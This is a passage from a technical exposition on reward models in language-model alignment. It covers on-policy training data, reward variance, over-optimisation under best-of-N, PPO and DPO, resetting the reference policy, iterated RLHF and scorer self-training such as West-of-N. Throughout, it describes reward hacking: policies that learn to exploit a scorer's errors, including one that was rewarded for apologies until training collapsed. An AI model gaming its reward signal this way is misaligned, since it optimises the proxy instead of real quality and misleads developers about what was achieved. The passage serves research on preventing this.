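Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this trade-off. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of pairs that came from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other pairs were UltraFeedback's own. ArmoRM served as the gold model and labelled everything:

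| On-policy share of training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on offline answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

The first scorer was right three times out of four on offline pairs but less than three times out of five on the policy's answers, so a developer who tested it only on offline pairs would overestimate its accuracy on the policy's answers. Distribution shift explains only part of this drop. Training entirely on the policy's answers recovered only about 7 of the 17.5 points, perhaps because two answers from one model are often close in quality and therefore hard to rank.

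A scorer trained on an equal mixture of the policy's answers and offline answers was within 2 points of the best accuracy on the policy's answers and within half a point of the best on offline answers. This is a good reason to train a scorer on both sources if it has to label both. But the table describes the policy before training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts as the policy changes.

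An experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives weaker support for using offline answers. It trained reward models on answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both, and then trained the policy against each. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with its own answers, 22.4% with Gemini's and 30.7% with both. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the mixture did no better than the policy's answers alone (0.303 compared with 0.304). GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, and the paper suggests that the scorer picked up superficial features from the stronger model's answers that GPT-4.1 favours.

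### Why accuracy doesn't predict training success

The last column of the table shows reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled independently. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. If one reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, the variance is 0.25. If another scores them 0.05 and −0.05, the variance is 0.0025. Both models rank the answers identically, so they are equally accurate, but the second gives reinforcement learning a much weaker training signal.

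Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the second scorer's variance is 100 times smaller, so its lower bound on training time is 4.6 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the scorer's. Training with a perfectly accurate scorer can therefore be arbitrarily slow if the scorer gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write.

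To test this, they compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order, and put all the scorers on a common scale. The compressed scorer ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, but it improved the policy more slowly than the imperfect scorers. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on an imperfect scorer also beat training on the original gold scores. With longer training, however, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect scorers and could then fall.

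After one epoch, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on offline answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few scorers, including the one compressed on purpose, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Policies trained with accurate scorers generally reached a given true reward while moving less from the initial policy.

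Variance also matters less for some uses of a scorer. Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for it, regardless of variance. Variance shouldn't affect DPO's winner-and-loser labels either, but it does affect soft labels and margins.

Variance also depends on the policy, so there may be no single best scorer. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. One of the four always produced the highest variance and the largest rise in its own score, but it was so inaccurate that the policies trained against it did not give the best answers.

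In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They then trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score made little difference to the policy's results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe for their own policy, rather than download the finished model.

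### Scorers that follow the policy

Several recent methods update the scorer during training and anchor it to different information from outside the policy. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), trains a scorer to distinguish human-written demonstrations from the policy's answers. As the policy improves, the cues that separated the two stop working, so PARED alternates between refitting the scorer on recent answers and updating the policy. The demonstrations provide a fixed human standard, but the scorer learns what resembles them rather than what people would prefer. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step and gives the reward model a reference answer to each question, which limits the method to tasks where such an answer exists.

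In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let the scorer read the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes as it processes an answer. After each policy update, they retrain a small part of the scorer on the answers it rated highest and lowest. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. A control that retrained the scorer's output layer on the scorer's own labels, without hidden states, reached 31.0%. On summaries, the full method raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the control lowered it to 66.9%.

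The hidden states clearly carried useful information, since replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval result to 25.4%. It is less clear that the scorer tracked the policy, because its accuracy gain, from 72.3% to 78.6%, was measured on UltraFeedback's test pairs, which are offline answers rather than the policy's own.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) retrains the scorer on pairs of the policy's answers from before and after an update, and labels the newer answer as better. The resulting policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed scorer. The scorer's average on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because of reasoning questions. But the labels are right only if the update improved the answers. If the policy instead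 learned to exploit the scorer, the labels would train the scorer to prefer the exploit. The method drops pairs where the current scorer strongly prefers the older answer, but this might not remove the exploits, because the current scorer is the one that rates them too highly.

After any of these updates, the scorer's earlier labels on the offline pairs no longer come from the same model as its labels on new answers. A developer who wants one standard for both has to rescore the offline pairs after every update, along with any on-policy pairs kept from earlier rounds.

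## Optimising against the same scorer over repeated rounds

A scorer's errors can mislead training even if they average zero across the policy's answers. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, which the scorer is especially likely to have overrated.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Best-of-N with N = 64 then works out like this:

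1. The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41.
2. The expected maximum of 64 standard normal draws is about 2.34, so the winning score averages 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.31.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of any score. The winner's true quality is about 1.66, and the other 1.66 is error.

The improvement predicted by the scores is therefore twice the real improvement. Selecting from the same 64 answers with a perfect scorer would gain 2.34, and this scorer would need about 1,300 answers to match that. Halving all its scores would make the prediction accurate, but the same answer would still score highest.

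In general, the share of a score gain that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the scores, as Gao and colleagues show in their 2022 study of over-optimisation. The same ratio applies when a training loop pairs the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With eight answers per prompt, the two differ by an average of 4.03 in score but only 2.01 in quality.

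Scoring the answers again with the same model doesn't help. A reward model with fixed parameters gives the same answer the same score every time, so the average of ten scores still contains the whole error. If each scoring had a new, independent error, averaging ten would cut the error variance to 0.1, and 91% of the apparent gain would be real. A judge that writes out its reasoning may vary between runs, and averaging reduces that variation but not its consistent mistakes, which recur in every round that uses the same judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges, whose disagreement can't reveal an error they all share.

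### When more selection makes answers worse

In the example above, true quality keeps rising with N, but more slowly than the score. True quality would fall only if the errors were larger among the highest-scoring answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs, in which the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31, and best-of-N first raises this to about 0.68. As N grows towards 4,096, the sample becomes more likely to include the worst of the overrated outputs, which best-of-N then selects, and the true reward falls towards 0.10.

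A second scorer in the same example overrates an output that the policy already produces often. Even optimisation restricted to one adjustable parameter reaches a score of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. Keeping the policy close to its starting point gives little protection against the scorer's errors on common outputs.

Accuracy tests might not reveal that a predicted improvement is false. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case of distribution shift in which a model is accurate on its data, but none of the improvement it predicts is real.

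Reward models for language can fail in similar ways. Huang and colleagues describe one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, its scores rose, and training collapsed.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in true quality with the gold-model method. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against the proxies, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

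best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

The formulas also imply that quality falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

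Larger proxies and more data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training for four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but one pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. This matters for a loop that keeps reusing its original human judgements. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

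Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports a later open-source version of the experiment, in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. There, a strong enough penalty did prevent over-optimisation, but it significantly reduced quality.

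A developer can also reduce N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measures how true quality changes with score rank on a set of audited answers, and uses the result to decide when to limit selection. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

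Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even with a perfect ranking, the policy can only choose the best of these, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows no faster than √(2 log n).

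The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

Once K exceeds the term that depends on M, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Another round against the same scorer increases K but leaves M unchanged, because pseudo-labels don't add comparisons by the original judge. New judgements by that judge do increase M, but they raise the limit slowly. Increasing M from 100,000 to a million raises the second term's limit by 9% if p is 1, and by 20% if p is 0.001.

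The model assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise to new answers and start with knowledge from pretraining. The formula is therefore better evidence of diminishing returns than of the exact point where a particular loop should stop. It also doesn't predict how far quality falls after that point.

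### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

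Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. With weak KL penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO and the larger models were less prone to this decline, but correcting for answer length didn't remove it. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted the win rate well, so a developer couldn't rely on either to decide when to stop training.

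Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the dataset contains two comparisons between A and B, one won by each. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, every policy that does the same minimises DPO's loss. A policy that produces A and B 50% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and the unlabelled C 98% of the time. In a small simulation, training moved probability from the labelled sequences to unlabelled ones.

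Adding on-policy samples can bring answers like C into the data for the scorer to label. This helps if the scorer rates C correctly, but if it overrates C, the new labels reinforce the drift.

Two recent methods try to limit over-optimisation without sampling new answers during training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that DPO's built-in penalty approximates KL divergence only near the reference policy. Their method multiplies each pair's loss by the kind of weight that Ackermann and colleagues used to retrain the scorer, with a limit on extreme values.

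In a summarisation test with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold model, when the penalty was weak, most of the methods tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version stayed level or kept improving, partly because the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the offline answers, so training gradually stops. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0 its win rate was 6.3%, above DPO's 5.8% but below the 6.9% of χPO, an earlier method with stronger regularisation.

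These weights often can't be computed for pooled offline datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that doesn't use them. PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. When generating, it favours answers that are likely under all the resulting policies. If one policy gives an answer 40% probability and another gives it 1%, PEPO uses the 1%, apart from a correction for differences in scale.

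Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of prompts and answers, PEPO produces a policy competitive with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. PEPO also improved on DPO in tests with four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Relying on agreement among policies trained on different parts of the data protects against chance errors in one part. But if the same scorer labelled every part, all the policies could learn its consistent errors and agree on the wrong answer.

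### Resetting the reference each round

Some training loops make the latest policy the reference policy for the next round. If the scorer stays fixed, this weakens the KL penalty with every round, even though the developer never changes β.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives the ideal result of one round as

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

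π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(T·r/β).

Ideally, T rounds against the same scorer, each with a penalty of β, produce the same policy as a single round starting from π₀ with a penalty of β/T. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.1.

If the reference stays at π₀, the ideal policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β) in every round, and later rounds can bring the actual policy closer to it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a choice of objective. Keeping the reference fixed penalises departure from the first policy, while resetting it every round optimises the score without that penalty. A developer can collect fresh samples in each round either way.

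Take the two answers from the first section again. The reference policy produces A 20% of the time, and the scorer puts A one point above B. With β = 1, the ideal policies are:

| Rounds | Effective penalty with resets | Share of A with resets | Share of A with a fixed reference | Effect of a half-point error on the odds, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% | 40% | 2.7 times |
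| 3 | 0.33 | 83% | 40% | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 97% | 40% | 12 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | More than 99.9% | 40% | 148 times |

With a fixed reference, the half-point error multiplies the odds by 1.6 however many rounds there are.

Monitoring each round separately can hide the total change. In this example, the policy's KL divergence from the previous round's policy never exceeds about 0.12, and the four steps sum to 0.36. After four rounds, however, its KL divergence from the first reference is 1.27. The first policy therefore remains a useful point of comparison even when it is no longer the reference.

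The effect of a small scoring error can also grow over repeated rounds. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the scorer rates one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces the favoured answer 73% of the time after one round and 99.3% after five. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) defines stability as the requirement that a small enough reward error causes only a small change, however many rounds follow. Repeated resets fail this requirement when two answers tie for the highest true reward, because any error in favour of one eventually gives it nearly all the probability.

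This problem can also arise in a loop without an explicit reference policy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses models that retrain on selected samples of their own output. If they train on nothing else, they converge on the outputs with the highest reward, and the variation in reward disappears. In the proof, the selection represents human preference. If a flawed scorer makes the selection instead, the policy converges on the outputs it scores highest.

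Raising the per-round penalty can slow or stop the fall in the effective penalty. If the penalty in round t is β_t, the effective penalty after T rounds is 1 / (1/β₁ + … + 1/β_T). Using Tβ in each of T rounds gives an effective penalty of β at the end. Starting at β and doubling the penalty every round keeps the effective penalty above β/2 for any number of rounds.

Another option is to use a mixture of the first and latest policies as the reference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) makes the reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. With a fixed scorer, repeated ideal updates lower the effective penalty towards αβ but never below it. At α = 0.1, the total effect can approach but not exceed that of ten rounds with full resets.

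A weaker penalty can improve the policy. Moving the reference did so in most of the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that reducing DPO's penalty generally improved performance until the penalty became too small. A few resets may help if the original β is too large. The scorer's average score can't be used to decide when to stop, because in the ideal case it rises whether or not quality is improving.

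The 1/T result assumes that every round reaches its ideal policy, which real training rarely does. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, show that incomplete training adds a departure from the ideal update in each round. With winner-and-loser labels, the result also depends on how long each round lasts. But resetting the reference still returns the policy's implied rewards to zero, so the loss no longer counts the policy's earlier movement. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that a policy trained on noisy preferences can carry its bias into the next round in this way.

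Some evidence suggests that restarting helps. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated rounds of DPO, each using the initial model as both the starting point and the reference. Neither of the two personality traits it tracked in this setting grew stronger over the rounds. But the rejected answers came from earlier models rather than from a reward model's ranking, so this is only indirect evidence about a loop with a shared scorer.

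### What changes when each round brings new labels

Repeated rounds look much better when people, or a gold model standing in for them, judge the new answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect of dividing training into k rounds, with fresh feedback and a newly trained reward model in each. If the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold score is

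R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The improvement over a single round is b·d·log k. It comes from reducing the errors that grow as the policy moves away from the scorer's training data. The selection error in the opening example would remain, because even a newly trained scorer overrates some of the answers it ranks highest.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. Each round had three stages:

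1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them.
2. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, starting from the same base model each time.
3. They trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

The experiment compared different ways of carrying over the preference data, the reward models and the policy from round to round. It ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for most configurations and four for one.

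Pooling the preference data from every round worked best. Using only the latest data or a sample of constant size from all the rounds also beat a single round, but by less. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200, whereas in the fourth round all three ways of handling the data kept it positive. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one, although some combinations came close to matching pooled data when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

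The total amount of data probably explains much of this. A single round supplied only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Pooling four rounds gave 4,000. The benefit might be smaller for a scorer that starts with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, although labels on the policy's latest answers could still fill gaps in its training data.

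Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, but didn't rescue the most over-optimised runs. Better labels in later rounds therefore don't guarantee recovery from a bad early round.

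For most methods, gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The gap between the average proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the scores still diverged when the policy moved far enough from its starting point.

A loop with a fixed scorer lacks new judgements, the main source of these improvements. When the policy finds an answer that the scorer overrates, the scorer labels it as good, and pooling the pairs from every round preserves that mistake. More rounds then resemble a longer version of Wolf and colleagues' first round, in which quality collapsed. A developer who wants the benefits they report needs new labels from people or another source outside the loop, as well as new samples.

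Wolf and colleagues didn't measure this difference directly by comparing their results with a run that had the same number of rounds but no new gold labels after the first round. They also used no offline human pairs, relabelling or DPO, and their gold model's preferences never changed. Their KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the choice of reference policy probably had little effect, and the results provide little evidence about how quickly resetting that policy would cause harm in practice.

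## Training the scorer on its own labels

A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and new human labels are expensive. The developer can keep the scorer up to date more cheaply by retraining it on its own labels. The scorer labels pairs of the policy's answers as before, but the developer now adds those labeled pairs to the scorer's training set as well as the policy's. The retrained scorer then labels the next batch.

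Training the scorer on its own labels adds the policy's latest answers to its training data, which should help with distribution shift. But nobody has checked the labels on those answers, and by the data processing argument, labels computed from old human judgements add no new information about human preferences.

### Confirmation bias

Training a model on labels it produced itself is called self-training. Its best-known failure is confirmation bias. The model mislabels an example, trains on the mistake and becomes more confident in it, so it makes the same mistake on the next batch.

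The scorer's loss explains why it learns so little from unfiltered pseudo-labels. If d is the scorer's gap between two answers and q is the label's probability that the first is better, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q. A soft pseudo-label sets q to the scorer's own probability, σ(d), so the derivative is zero and the scorer learns nothing from the pair. A hard label assigns probability 1 to whichever answer already scores higher, so training can only widen the gap. With hard labels, the derivative's magnitude is 0.45 when the scorer gave its preferred answer a 55% probability and 0.05 when it gave 95%, so the largest updates come from the labels most likely to be wrong.

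If the score gap between each pair of responses could change independently, self-training would never change a ranking. In a real network, widening one gap also changes others, so accuracy can rise or fall. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that training on every pseudo-label leaves performance unchanged.

Keeping human labels in the mixture doesn't necessarily correct the scorer's mistake. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, but the scorer predicts 45% because it was trained on an unlucky sample. The developer retrains it on equal numbers of human labels and hard pseudo-labels for this comparison. The pseudo-labels all favor the other kind of answer, so the average label for the kind people prefer is 30%. The scorer's prediction moves from 45% to 30%, and the next round produces the same pseudo-labels.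 Human labels would have to make up more than 83% of the data to bring the average above 50%.

With soft pseudo-labels in the same mixture, the scorer would move to 52.5%, then 56.3%, and eventually 60%. Soft labels therefore delay the correction but don't prevent it, as hard labels can. Without any human labels on this kind of comparison, the scorer would stay at 45% with soft labels and fall towards zero with hard ones. This is a risk for the policy's new answers, because the human-labelled pairs may contain nothing like them.

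### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the doubtful labels by choosing which pairs to label. It samples N answers to a prompt and keeps only the two that the current scorer rates highest and lowest.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and models with 11 billion parameters. Half of the human preference data trained the first scorer. The starting policy then wrote 64 summaries of each post in the other half, and a knockout tournament found the best and worst. A new reward model trained on equal parts human pairs and West-of-N pairs. The comparison included ordinary self-training, which labels two random summaries, and a version that paired the best summary with a random one:

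| Reward model's training data | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| With ordinary self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| With best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| With West-of-N | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The last column shows how often the summary the reward model picked from 64 beat a single summary from the starting policy. The judge, a smaller model trained on held-out human preferences, agreed with people on 71.3% of the pairs it hadn't seen. It wasn't trained on the reward model's labels, but both models could have learned the same bias if it runs through the whole dataset.

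The new reward model was right on 72.5% of held-out pairs, which matches the scorer that ran the tournament but doesn't improve on it. That scorer compared two summaries side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them one at a time, as the new model does. Training on the policy's own summaries probably also contributed to the higher win rate.

Pace and colleagues found that adding West-of-N pairs helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human labels. But other models had written most of the summaries that people labelled, so the comparison changes the source of both the summaries and the labels. It doesn't show that a pseudo-label is as useful as a human label on the same pair.

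Repeating the procedure after reinforcement learning, with each new reward model labelling the next set of pairs, gave smaller and smaller gains in held-out accuracy. However, the reward models kept getting better at picking the best of the policy's summaries.

### Why extreme pairs help

In the previous section's example, where quality and error vary equally, the scorer ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time. The answer it scores highest out of 64 is truly better than a random answer about 90% of the time, and better than the one it scores lowest about 99.9% of the time.

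Yet even when nearly all the labels are correct, the new scorer can learn to reward the wrong thing. In the same example, the best answer exceeds the worst by an average of 3.31 in both quality and scoring error. If the error is random, the new scorer can't learn it. But if the error comes from a recognisable feature, such as a friendly opening, that feature predicts the winner as well as quality does, and the labels alone don't determine which of the two the new scorer learns to reward.

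### The West-of-N guarantee

Pace and colleagues prove that the labels are probably correct when N is large. Let P(y beats y′) be the scorer's probability and P* the true probability that people prefer y. The theorem assumes that the two never differ by more than ε on any pair. If b and w are the best and worst answers, then as N grows without limit,

P*(b beats w) ≥ 1 − 2ε.

The proof takes three steps:

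1. The scorer's error on the chosen pair is at most ε, so P*(b beats w) ≥ P(b beats w) − ε.
2. The method chose the pair with the highest P, so P(b beats w) is at least P(y beats y′) for any other pair, which in turn is at least P*(y beats y′) − ε.
3. Together these give P*(b beats w) ≥ P*(y beats y′) − 2ε for every pair. If there is a pair on which people are unanimous, its P* is 1, and the result follows.

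Both assumptions are demanding. The error bound has to hold for every pair, so average accuracy doesn't establish it. If people split 75–25 on some pair and the scorer predicts 50–50, ε is at least 0.25 and the theorem guarantees nothing better than chance. If the scorer reverses even one unanimous preference, ε exceeds 0.5 and the guarantee falls below zero.

The proof needs the bound to hold only for the chosen pair and the unanimous one. This weaker requirement doesn't help much, because the method selects the chosen pair for its extreme scores, where overrating is most likely.

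Unanimity is also doubtful, because under Bradley–Terry a preference probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite difference in reward. A good answer paired with a page of gibberish might come close, but a policy is unlikely to produce both in 64 attempts. If people split 80–20 on the most one-sided pair available and ε is 0.1, the guarantee is 60%. The guarantee could easily be lower for a question of taste.

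The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often as N rose, and the paper reports no sign of reward hacking up to N = 64. These results don't rule out problems at larger N, or errors that GPT-4 also makes.

### Reward Learning on Policy

Another method treats the policy's most common answer as the better one. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first train a scorer and a policy in the usual way, then continue as follows:

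1. Sample ten answers to each instruction from the trained policy.
2. Group together answers that mean the same thing, using a model that tests whether each implies the other.
3. If the largest group is big enough, take its highest-scoring answer as the winner and a random answer from another group as the loser.
4. Retrain the scorer on these pairs and the human ones, then train a new policy from the original starting point.

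The scorer only chooses among answers in the largest group, so the label mostly reflects what the policy tends to write. This makes sense for a question with one right answer, but the most common summary of a post isn't necessarily the best. If the first policy has learned to exploit the scorer, the largest group may well consist of answers that do so.

On AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, the new policy beat a reference model 50.2% of the time according to simulated annotators, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human annotators, the figures were 57.4% and 55.1%. A variant that trained the scorer's internal representations on the policy's answers without preference labels reached 49.1% with simulated annotators and 56.5% with human ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the new answers rather than from their labels.

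Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the labelling version as a baseline for their method of reweighting human labels. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, while ordinary PPO averaged 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it scored 7.7 points below PPO on summaries and 5.3 below on chat. It scored 2.3 points above PPO on chat with Pythia.

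Three seeds with such a wide spread are too few to show that the method is worse on average. The comparison on summaries was also uneven, because the method trained on 200,000 samples and PPO on 300,000. The wide spread is still a problem, since a developer usually trains a final model only once.

### Keeping only confident labels

Confidence filtering drops the pairs that the scorer labels with low confidence. In semi-supervised reward modelling, a method from He, Wang and colleagues, the scorer trains on a small set of labelled pairs, labels the rest, and keeps those it labels with at least 80% confidence. It then retrains on these and the original labelled pairs, and repeats the cycle.

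They tested three models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known better answers. Gemma-2B started with a quarter of the labels and Llama-3-8B with a sixteenth. PairRM, an existing 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, received no new labels at all:

| Scorer | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
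| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

These large gains carried over to a policy. DPO on pairs labelled by the final Gemma scorer produced a policy that scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 1.76 when the scorer from before self-training labelled the pairs.

Filtering can help even when the scorer gets most pairs wrong. PairRM's accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8%, worse than guessing, to 88.9%. Presumably its confident labels were mostly right, and learning from them helped it judge pairs it had been getting wrong.

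Training a scorer on its own labels can also leave its mistakes uncorrected or make them worse. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, PairRM fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. Gemma stayed at about 36% throughout, and even training on all the original labels would have raised it only to 37.5%. He and colleagues attribute this to opposing length biases, since the easier chat questions favour longer answers and the harder ones favour shorter answers. A confidence filter keeps any label the scorer is confident about, including labels that reflect a length bias.

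The threshold works only if the scorer's confidence matches its accuracy. Gemma's did, and self-training improved the match, but the researchers could check this only because the "unlabelled" pairs came from existing datasets whose labels they had hidden. The policy's new answers have no labels to check against. Optimisation also steers the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates, so the scorer's confidence is least trustworthy on pairs containing those answers, which are the most important to label correctly.

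Filtering further improved West-of-N, although earlier work on the same kind of summaries found that dropping low-confidence human labels made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that close calls are still useful when people label them. A person's label on a close call gives the scorer information about the kind of pair it can't yet judge, while the scorer's own label is mostly noise.

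### A policy that ranks its own answers

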